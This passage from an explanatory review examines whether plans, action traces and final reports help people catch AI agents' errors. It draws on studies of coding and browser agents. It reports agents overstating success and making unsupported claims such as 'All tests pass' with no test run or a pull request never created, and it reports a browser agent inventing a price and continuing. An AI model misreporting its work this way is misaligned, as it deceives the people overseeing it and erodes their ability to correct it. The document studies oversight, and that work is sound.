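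In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that some developers told agents to mark tasks as done only after the developers had explicitly approved them. Some agents ignored such requests, even after repeated complaints.

Many Claude Code users no longer get a to-do list. Since version 2.1.268, the software has provided the list tools by default only for Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Anthropic says that newer models keep track of their work without a written checklist, and that the tools take up space in the prompt. Both reasons are about how the model works, but users had been reading the list too. Claude Code still provides the tools for every model in background and cloud sessions, which people are least likely to watch.

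### Plans that the user approves

A plan that the user approves before work starts can look just like a to-do list, but it has a different purpose. *Claude Code Tools*, a blogger's list from December 2025, includes one tool for the to-do list and two for entering and leaving plan mode, in which Claude proposes a plan and waits for the user's approval.

Claude Code waits indefinitely for the user to approve the plan, whereas ChatGPT's deep research could start after a countdown. Users can set Claude Code's ordinary multiple-choice questions to close after one, five or ten minutes, but this setting doesn't apply to plan approval.

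Asking the user to approve a plan lets them object before the agent starts work. In the delivery-fee example, a reviewer who knew the shop could have read "Edit checkout.py, run the delivery tests" and asked about discounts. The approved plan also gives her something fixed to compare with the result. A to-do list is less useful for this because the model can rewrite it during the run to match what it does. The agent may not follow the approved plan, so someone has to compare the plan with the log to find out whether it did.

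### Three measures of the gap

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' plans and final reports with their actions in 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers chose to contribute to. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its final report. To produce sequences simple enough for software to compare, they sorted every planned step, tool call and claim into one of six types: read, write, execute, network, orchestrate (managing task lists and subagents) and other.

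Here is an invented case. A programmer asks an agent to raise the time limit in a shop's payment settings.

| Record | Sequence | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute, execute | Read the settings, change the limit, run the tests, build the program |
| Log | read, read, write | Reads the settings, reads a second file, changes the limit |
| Report | write, execute | "I changed the limit and ran the tests." |

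Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. The software finds the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both the plan and the log, even if other steps come in between. In this example, that series is "read, write", which covers two of the four planned steps. Divergence is therefore 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, meaning half of the plan is missing from the log. A score of 0 would mean that every planned step appears in the log in the planned order.

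Omission is the share of tool calls that no claim in the report refers to. The log has three calls, and the report mentions only the edit, so omission is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The claim about the tests doesn't affect this score because the log contains no test run.

Repair compares the report with both the plan and the log. The plan contains the report's "write, execute" in that order, so it contains 2/2 = 1 of the report. The log contains only "write", which is 1/2 = 0.5. Repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to what the agent planned than to what it did, and a negative score means the opposite. If the agent had written only "I changed the limit", repair would fall to 0 but omission would still be 0.67, so only repair reflects the false claim in this example.

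### Departures from the plan

In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, mean divergence was 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps.

This figure is rougher than it looks because the researchers sorted planned steps and actions into only six types. If an agent plans to run the tests and then runs a command that only lists some files, both count as "execute", so the planned step appears to have taken place. A typical log had 59 tool calls, so it would contain something of the right type for most plans, and the figure could miss many abandoned steps. It could also count steps as abandoned that the agent never planned, because a language model extracted the plans from the agents' prose and sometimes invented steps. When the researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand, 33 were not in the text.

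In 535 sessions, the agent stated its plans both in a structured task list and in prose, and the two agreed only weakly, with an F1 score of 0.275, where 1 is complete agreement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich explain that an agent usually writes the list early, in terms of the user's request, and the prose later, after it has read some code. "Fix the delivery fee" and "I'll open checkout.py and change the total" could describe the same work without matching, so the low score doesn't prove that the agents contradicted themselves. Still, a user who follows the task list sees a different description of the work from the one in the agent's messages.

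Abandoning a plan is often the right decision. If the agent in the delivery-fee example had planned to edit only checkout.py and then found discounts.py, it should have changed its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw on Lucy Suchman, who argued in the 1980s that people use plans as resources while acting, but that plans don't control what they do. Their data fit this view, since divergence from the plan did not predict whether a developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35).

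The result is a good reason not to treat every unfinished step as a fault. It doesn't rule out harm from departures, because the interval is compatible with a modest effect and the study counted only one kind of correction. If an agent skips a planned test run, there may be no bad line for anyone to correct until a customer finds the bug. The divergence score also treats skipping the tests like skipping a command that turned out to be unnecessary. A user would expect to find out from the final report which step the agent dropped and why.

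### What the final report leaves out

Across 5,115 sessions, the final report referred to an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

A short report is meant to leave things out, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich agree that a complete one would be as long as the log. Their figure probably also understates how much an agent tells a user who follows the whole conversation. They compared the last message with the log of the entire session, but a session may contain several requests. The last message may deal with only one of them, and the agent may have described its other work in earlier replies. In Tang and colleagues' data, Claude Code sessions had a median of five user messages.

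A second measure has a similar weakness. The researchers gave a model only the final report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. The lists had a mean F1 score of 0.202 against the agent's log, which the researchers describe as recovering about a fifth of what the agent did. The score is low mostly because the reports are much shorter than the logs. A perfectly accurate report of four actions from a log of 59 would score only about 0.13.

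Users also can't tell much about whether the work needs fixing from how much a report leaves out. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

To answer the reply properly, researchers have to ask whether reports leave out things the user needs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, came closer to this. They gave an agent 37 bug-fixing tasks, each in four stages: investigate, fix the bug, run the tests and assess the remaining risks. After each stage, a model wrote questions about what had happened so far, such as what had failed, what the agent had assumed and what it had left unresolved. A model then answered the same questions from different records:

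| What the model could read | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions so far | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the reasoning | 92.7% |

Some of these questions may have been trivial, so two models separately marked a sample as relevant or irrelevant to a supervisor's decisions. On the questions both marked relevant, the model answering them scored 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full record. This 36-point gap is nearly as large as the overall gap, so agents were also leaving out relevant details.

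In one task, on the web framework Django, the agent noticed a possible problem on sites with certain custom user models. After a password change, opening the site from another device might produce a server error instead of logging the person out. The agent's progress reports didn't convey this condition. A developer deciding whether to release the agent's code change would want to know about it, and she couldn't find it by checking whether the original bug was gone.

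Often the agent had mentioned the subject but given too little detail. Two people who examined a sample of the missing information estimated that this accounted for 55% to 59% of the gap. In another Django task, the report mentioned a test with a fake version of a database program, but didn't identify the two scripts the agent had written for it or explain what each one tested.

Length explains only part of this. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reports at about the same total length, the share of correct answers rose by about eight points, a small part of the 40-point gap. So the agents could have used their space better, although the rewriting model had access to the full record.

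These percentages don't measure what a person would learn, because models wrote the questions, answered them and did most of the grading. Xu and colleagues warn that their method can favour details such as exact file names. Too few of the 37 tasks were difficult. The finding that reports leave out relevant risks is more dependable than the size of the gap.

A user can get some of the missing information by asking the agent. When Xu and colleagues put the questions to the agent that had done the work, it answered 93.6% correctly. But the developer in the first Django task would have to ask about custom user models and second devices, and she has no reason to think of either.

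### Reports that resemble the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could calculate a repair score for 2,327 sessions. The median was exactly zero, and 38.7% of the scores were positive, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log.

When an agent did everything in the planned order, its report was usually closer to the log. The more agents diverged from their plans, the more repair there was (a correlation of 0.55), and in the sessions with the most divergence, reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan. This result concerns the order and types of actions that a report implies. The researchers don't claim that these reports were wrong about the outcome or that the agents meant to mislead anyone.

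Some of this pattern could come from how the scores work, because both use the log. In a session where the agent mostly read files, any plan full of edits gets a high divergence score. The software sorted claims into types by looking for certain words, so it probably mislabelled some. If it wrongly labels a claim as an edit, a log full of reads won't contain a match, and the repair score also rises, even if the plan had no influence on the report. The researchers ruled out the lengths of the records as an explanation, but the mix of actions could still matter. They could test this by repeating the comparison with plans from other sessions. The measure is also coarse, because a report with four claims can produce only a few different scores.

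If the pattern is real, checking the final report against the ticked list may not reveal an agent's mistakes. In the train example, the plan had a tick beside "keep refundable fares", and the report described a refundable ticket. A traveller could think the report independently confirmed the tick, but both repeated the same mistake.

### Claims that the log doesn't support

A report that leaves out most of the log can still be accurate in what it includes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared individual claims with the logs by hand, and several had nothing behind them:

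| Claim in the final report | What the log contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Twelve reads and commands. The commands search the text of test files, but none runs a test | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Three edits and a check of the repository's status, but no push | No |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands that inspect an automated test run, but none that creates a pull request | No |
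| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Yes |

The study can't show how common such claims are. A language model judged most of the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, and a person checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found support for 66 of those claims, but the person for only 36. Because agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the model's verdicts. The 99 claims can't be used to estimate a rate either, because the researchers selected them to cover each of the model's possible verdicts. More than four-fifths of the sessions also came from Claude Code, so any rate would have described mainly one product. Claude Code's share had fallen to 68.8% in the September 2026 release of the collection, *SWE-chat* (2026).

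*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) also studied this collection, using human judges. One researcher compared 435 reports with the preceding conversation and tool calls, and a second verified the judgements. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37%), and 100 of those had two or more. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records could support, so some of these claims may have been true.

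Yang and colleagues don't present 37% as the rate for coding agents in general, or even for the whole collection. The sessions come from public projects whose developers agreed to share them, and the researchers could not settle every claim from the surviving records. Even if the true rate is well below 37%, a developer who relies on these reports daily will often see such claims.

To learn what kinds of claims go wrong, they studied a separate set of 339 that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. Many of the cases they describe contain real work:

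- An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository instead of the contributor's copy, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed.
- An agent reported "All clean" after running a tool that checks code for errors. It had filtered the output down to a line giving the number of files checked. The line showed that the check had run, but not that it had found no errors, and a later check found a formatting error.
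- An agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" after pushing a fix. The health check was genuine, but it applied to the version without the fix.

A quick look at the log would reassure the reader in all three cases, because it shows the tests, the check and the healthy website. To catch the problem, she would have to notice a wrong destination, a filtered output or an old version number. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a strong model, the reports and logs and simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims, it found only about 60% of the ones that people had marked. A version built around the kinds of error in the study found 87%.

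When users challenged one of these claims, sorting out the problem took a median of three more user messages and nearly six minutes of recorded agent activity. Some of that time went into finishing work that the agent had already reported as done.

Tang and colleagues looked for such problems in far more sessions, but in less detail. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, and found 16,118. In 22.6% of these episodes, not of all sessions, the agent had misreported its own progress, for example by saying a feature worked when the developer immediately found that it didn't.

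Misreporting's share of problems grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting didn't necessarily become more common. Problems overall became rarer per user message over that period, so misreporting may only have declined more slowly than the rest. Terminal sessions also made up more of the later data, and misreporting was a larger share of problems in them (26.7%) than in code editors (20.4%). When Tang and colleagues analysed terminal and code-editor sessions separately, the increase was no longer statistically significant in either.

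The count includes only problems that a developer noticed and complained about. If an agent falsely writes "All tests pass" and nobody checks, the session contains no objection for the model to find. Among problems of all kinds that were visibly resolved, 91% were resolved after the developer objected, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3%.

A developer can easily check some claims once she decides to. She can search Claude Code's transcript for the test command and see that the agent never ran it, or open the project's page and see that pull request 117 isn't there. The mistake behind the "Done" report is harder to find, because the agent's log contains a real push and 225 passing tests. To notice it, she has to know which branch the changes were supposed to reach.

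## Do traces help people find an agent's errors?

The developer who reads "Done" can open a log full of real work and still not notice the wrong destination. Researchers can measure how often people miss such errors by giving them runs with known mistakes and counting how many they find. Few have done this with agents, and most of their experiments are small.

### A browser agent in ordinary use

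Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft Research, and published them in February 2026. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts, read a description of every action, watch the live browser, and click on an action to see a screenshot from that moment. The agent also prompts them for approval before it does anything irreversible.

The researchers first had 12 employees of a large technology firm give the agent three tasks at once, to encourage them to switch between runs. All were familiar with agents, but none had used Magentic-UI. They could interrupt the agent, correct it and try again, so the results show what the person and the agent achieved together.

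| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the basket | 9 | 1 |
| Save every tuna appetizer from a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 12 | 10 |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the trace that the basket held three items and believed it, but there were only two.

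The aquarium task went wrong most often because the agent couldn't find the youth price. In six attempts, it made up an estimate and continued. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching.

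Participants didn't always check the agent's work when they saw a problem. One noticed that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

The 10 wrong results out of 12 mostly show that the agent was bad at one awkward task. The relevant result for traces is that three of six people noticed the invented price, but six people are far too few to estimate a rate.

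### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. They tested these with 12 people from a large technology firm, eight of whom had taken part before.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short explanation of the answer with links to screenshots. The specification was a checklist of requirements that a correct answer must meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that nobody in the family wanted guest tickets. The full trace stayed available beside each display. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the result was correct, with "insufficient information" as a third option.

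| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The order is plausible, since a checklist directs the reader to what she asked for and a flowchart to what the agent did, but the evidence for it is thin. The percentages for wrong answers amount to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display was also tested on a different set of three tasks, so the errors in the specification may have been easier to see. The scoring differed slightly too, because "insufficient information" counted as correct for both of the wrong answers in the citation display but for only one of the two in each of the others.

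Participants also spent over two minutes longer on each task with the specification, and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may have come from the extra time, or from the long trace, which the specification was meant to save them from reading.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

The study's most useful result may be that half of the 12 participants explained accepting a wrong answer at least once by writing that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

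In one task, the agent had to find the worst-rated series with more than one season that starred Ted Danson and was available on Amazon Prime Video. A sensible process would be to list his series, drop those that ran for one season, check which are on Prime, and compare the ratings. An agent could follow this process and still miss the right series at any step by overlooking a search result or misreading a page. This agent answered *Mr. Mayor*, but the correct answer was *CSI: Cyber*.

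A reasonable process is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, because wrong runs usually have one too. An odd process can be a good reason to reject the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of the right runs and 85% of the wrong ones. Someone who sees a reasonable process should raise her estimate that the answer is right from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. If the process looks odd, she should lower her estimate from 50% to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%.

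Participants did find some errors by looking at the agent's process. When the task was to find Yellowstone hikes recommended by people with children, one participant noticed that the agent had no step for checking whether a reviewer had children. But when the agent includes the right step and does it badly, as with "Filtered and sorted results" in the train example, a summary of the process looks the same as it would for a correct run.

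People often overlook missing steps too. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment with flawed written reasoning, participants failed to notice an omitted step in nearly 60% of cases. Their agreement with the incomplete reasoning averaged 4.00 on a seven-point scale, only slightly below the 4.21 for reasoning without a flaw.

Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers because the display included evidence, regardless of what the evidence showed. Others missed the relevant screenshot because it was one of several behind the same link. Hiding the process would not easily solve these problems, because participants also complained that the specification and citations left them unsure how the agent had got from one point to the next.

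### A redesigned trace

The researchers then combined the specification with the full trace. The new display put a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross beside each requirement, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to highlighted passages and screenshots. The old display had the same trace and screenshots without these aids.

Twelve new participants from a large technology firm each judged four answers with each display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

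| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when they found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they found the error (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when they missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

To compare such different measures, the researchers converted each difference into an effect size called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, with a small correction for small samples. Confidence in missed errors rose by 1.18 points, and the standard deviation was about 1.34. Dividing these gives 0.88, and the correction lowers it to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

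An effect size from 12 people could easily have come out differently with another 12. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. (If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect.)

| Change with the new display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
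| Time to find an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence in missed errors | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call this no meaningful effect, which fairly describes what they observed, but the study was too small to show that the display makes no difference. The interval for time also includes zero, so the finding that people spotted errors faster is uncertain too.

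The small rise in accuracy, 4.2 percentage points, comes entirely from participants rejecting two right answers with the old display and none with the new one. They found no more errors with the new display. Each display had 24 judgements of wrong answers, and the reported averages for each group of judgements are possible only if participants missed 11 of the 24 with each display.

Their confidence also became a less useful sign of whether an answer was right. With the old display, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so users who felt doubtful had some reason to recheck the answer. With the new display, they were slightly more confident about the wrong answers they accepted (4.82) than about the right ones (4.71).

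This false confidence is the most worrying result, but it needs a second study. Of the nine intervals in the results, only this one excludes zero, and only just, so it could easily be luck. Some people also made more than one of the 22 judgements behind it.

A plausible cause is that the green ticks repeated the agent's claims in a form that looked like an inspection. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. One participant complained that the display never indicated any uncertainty.

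Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. For example, nine of the 12 verified arithmetic, which doesn't reveal whether the agent used the right prices.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with HANSEL, their tool for reopening an agent's pages. Participants identified 67.9% of wrong answers as wrong with it and 60.7% without it, but the overall difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

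### Code that passes its checks

Programmers can run an agent's work as well as read about it, so they might catch more errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a study from October. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two, it contained a silent defect, breaking one of the requirements but passing the automatic checks. In the other two, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem.

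Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They couldn't see what the automatic checks tested, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones (4.12 and 4.30 in the first half of the session). The researchers don't give a comparable rate for the visible failures, but they report that participants readily identified those failures. Participants also had to get the code through the checks before they could move on.

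The rate varied widely between tasks, from 8% to 75%. The hardest defect to find merged two gym classes that ran back to back in the same room, and the easiest ignored refunds when adding up a member's bill. A different set of defects could have produced a very different average.

Few participants failed because they didn't check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 cases got:

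| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test.) The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 cases, people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Neither was likely to expose the billing defect. A participant could have found it by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance wasn't zero, but she would first have had to realize that refunds were a risk. In five cases, people had the evidence on the screen and didn't understand it.

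Participants had the agent's code and replies and didn't have to rely on a log of its steps, so this study is more about checking results than reading traces. But the passing checks had much the same effect as a reasonable process. They were real evidence that something had gone right, and participants also took them as evidence that the agent had met requirements the checks didn't cover.

Skill in the subject seems to matter more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is a problem for the traveller and the head teacher, who delegate work partly because they aren't experts in it.

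Halfway through, participants saw their results and learned that they had missed something. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks were relevant, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the gain, and people using an agent at home rarely get a list of the errors they have overlooked.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the researchers treat this result as tentative.

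The researchers also recorded where people looked, what they typed and how their bodies responded, hoping to find signs of careful checking. Participants typed nothing for 62% of the time on defects they fixed and 43% on those they missed, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. They also spent almost twice as long on defects they fixed (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of that time presumably went into the repair. Eye movements were not a useful signal, because differences across the whole group disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish successes from failures either.

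Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better than the sensors. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, out of 5, for the defect they fixed. People seem to know roughly when they have checked more carefully than usual, even though their confidence in the result hardly changes.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

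People who watch an agent live can also make mistakes. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this using 16 websites. (The lead author is Jingyu Tang, not the Ningzhi Tang who led the study of coding sessions.) Each site contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data.

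The researchers had 22 people do eight of the tasks themselves and supervise OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. When supervising, they watched recordings showing Operator's plan in text beside its actions in the browser. They let the video run to approve what Operator was doing, or skipped the task to object.

People avoided more of the manipulations when they supervised. Tang and colleagues write that people did better in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the avoidance rates in their results table rose in ten, were already 100% in four, and fell in two.

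It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the supervisor. When the researchers tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations unaided. In the supervised condition, people avoided those same 11 between 91% and 100% of the time, and they may have had little to do except let the agent continue. In the other five, Operator had stopped to ask the user, so these are a better test of human judgement:

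| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that assume consent | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| A false impression that an account is required | 40% | 25% |

Supervision helped with the first two, but each figure comes from only about 11 people. It helped partly because supervisors gave up quickly. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided a trick they hadn't identified. Skipping a task had no consequences for them in the experiment, but at home they would have had to do it themselves.

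Supervisors noticed slightly less of what was on the page, reporting that they saw no manipulation in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several said they had looked only at the item Operator picked. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one explained. Similarly, the traveller might watch her agent choose the £38 ticket and never look at the £61 one below it.

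The text beside the browser didn't solve this. Eight people said they switched back and forth between the two panels and often missed actions while doing so. Thirteen said they had to guess why Operator had made a choice. One supposed that it had picked the cheapest product, which was again plausible but unconfirmed.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise another comparison of ways to supervise computer-use agents, which found that the method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on users' ability to correct them.

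### Would other people do better?

The participants in the Magentic-UI studies all worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents, so they probably understood the displays better than most people would. They also knew the researchers wanted them to judge the answers, and half or more of those answers were wrong. In everyday use, people often have other things to do and no particular reason to expect a mistake, so they may check less carefully.

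Participants in the study of the redesigned trace had a browser, and many also used it to redo the task themselves, so their correct judgements don't show that the trace helped them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that redoing the task may have made the scores for the two displays more similar. Several participants said they wouldn't make this effort in everyday life, especially for unimportant tasks.

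The hand-made annotations probably also made the new display look more effective than it would be in a real product. There, software would have to pick out the requirements, the assumptions and the relevant parts of each screenshot, and it would sometimes choose badly. But a better system might check the requirements independently, which could remove some of the misleading ticks.

These points suggest that ordinary users would miss errors more often than the technology workers, who missed 11 in 24. But they might miss fewer, because people who choose their own tasks know what they want and may recognise a strange answer at once, and people about to spend their own money have more reason to be careful. The studies also used runs from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Newer models will make fewer mistakes of some kinds, and the remaining mistakes could be harder for people to find.

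Larger samples would settle some of this uncertainty. Suppose a new display raised the share of errors people found from 54% to 64%, which would be a useful improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need roughly 380 judgements of wrong answers for each display, compared with 24 in the study of the redesigned trace.

### The missing comparison

Every participant in the Magentic-UI studies had a trace, so the experiments can suggest which display is better but not whether having any trace is better than having none. People found 13 of 24 errors with the ordinary trace and a browser. The studies didn't measure how many they would have found with only the browser and the agent's answer. They might have found fewer, or they might have found more because they wouldn't have had a reasonable-looking process to reassure them.

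Other studies also don't isolate the effect of showing a trace. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compares a new display of coding runs with the ordinary log. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) comes closer because its comparison agent gave only a summary of its changes. But its new system, Pista, also let the 16 participants steer the agent, so the results don't separate the effect of the trace from the effect of steering.

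The closest study showed people a model's reasoning instead of an agent's actions. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave difficult science and maths problems to five groups of 25 high-school graduates. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the raw reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. Most participants could not check the answers by solving the problems themselves because the problems were too hard.

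People who saw the raw reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answers. The improvement came from accepting more of the right answers, 76% compared with 61%. People rejected about 45% of the wrong answers with the reasoning and 47% without it, as calculated from the same results. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures better support a milder conclusion, that reasoning made people more willing to accept right answers but didn't help them catch wrong ones. The group that saw arguments on both sides rejected the most wrong answers, about 53%.

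Two other experiments found that seeing an AI's reasoning can make people defer to it when they shouldn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information that they had. They still agreed with it more often when they saw its reasoning (81.3% for a brief version and 81.7% for a long one, compared with 77.3% for none). In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, written reasoning made people more likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but highlighting the relevant text had no significant effect.

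An action trace might help people find errors where reasoning doesn't, because it also contains results from outside the model, such as "no refund" in the train log. But people have to read far enough to reach the relevant line.

An experiment could test whether traces help by giving some people only an agent's answer and others the same answer with its trace. It would need to count right answers rejected as well as errors found, since anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything. Half of each group should also have a few minutes to search the web. If, among the people who can search, those with the trace find no more errors than those without it, then the time they spend reading it is wasted.

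## How much of the trace do people read in everyday work?

In the experiments with Magentic-UI, people read traces because researchers had asked them to judge the answers. At work, a developer who has delegated a bug fix can read every step, glance at the last few or ignore the trace. Most of the evidence on what people do comes from programmers, and very little of it measures reading directly.

### What developers say they do

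Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used coding agents daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

These developers rarely followed a run as it happened. Most never looked for the agent's reasoning, and the few who looked at reasoning or action logs skimmed them. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers split their work into small tasks, which left little to watch. One developer found that redirecting an agent midway didn't work, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

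They did check the work afterwards, but mostly with shortcuts instead of reading it in full. Several assumed the agent had followed its plan. One read the plan, objected to anything he disliked and didn't care "what it does in between". Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, since test results are quicker to read than code. Both habits are risky because agents often skip planned steps, and code can pass its tests and still be wrong.

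Developers also skimmed. One looked over the names of the new functions and asked the agent whether it needed any that looked odd. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request.

The last rule was to trust the agent when working with something unfamiliar. A developer using a library he didn't know said he usually had to trust the model. Another ran the same prompt through two agents and felt safer when their results agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

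Some developers were much stricter. One approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on his knowing exactly how the code worked. Another sometimes reviewed an agent's changes to existing systems more strictly than a person's. But a third, who was building a demonstration and didn't care about its design, let the agent "run wild". So, by their own account, these developers reviewed more carefully when more was at stake.

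Interviews are good for learning these reasons, but they are weaker evidence of how often people do something, because people may misremember their habits or want to seem careful. These 17 developers mostly delegated small tasks, and developers who give an agent several hours of work may have different habits.

### Four engineers and a spreadsheet

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers at a software company in the Philippines use Cline, an open-source coding agent, to write a script. The script was meant to search a folder for an Excel workbook with a "dashboard" sheet and copy its data into a new workbook.

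All four people paid attention at the start. Three read back through the conversation to check Cline's plan before they let it act, and the fourth skimmed it. While Cline wrote and ran the code, two looked around the room. A third provided the paper's title when Cline presented its results. At the end, they mainly checked the spreadsheet. One found inconsistencies and gave Cline clearer instructions until the result was right. Nobody changed the code once the spreadsheet looked correct.

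The engineers then answered questions without looking back at the code. None could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did. The number of functions is a poor test, since an engineer might forget it even for a script she wrote herself. If she has to maintain the script, not knowing what the first function does matters more.

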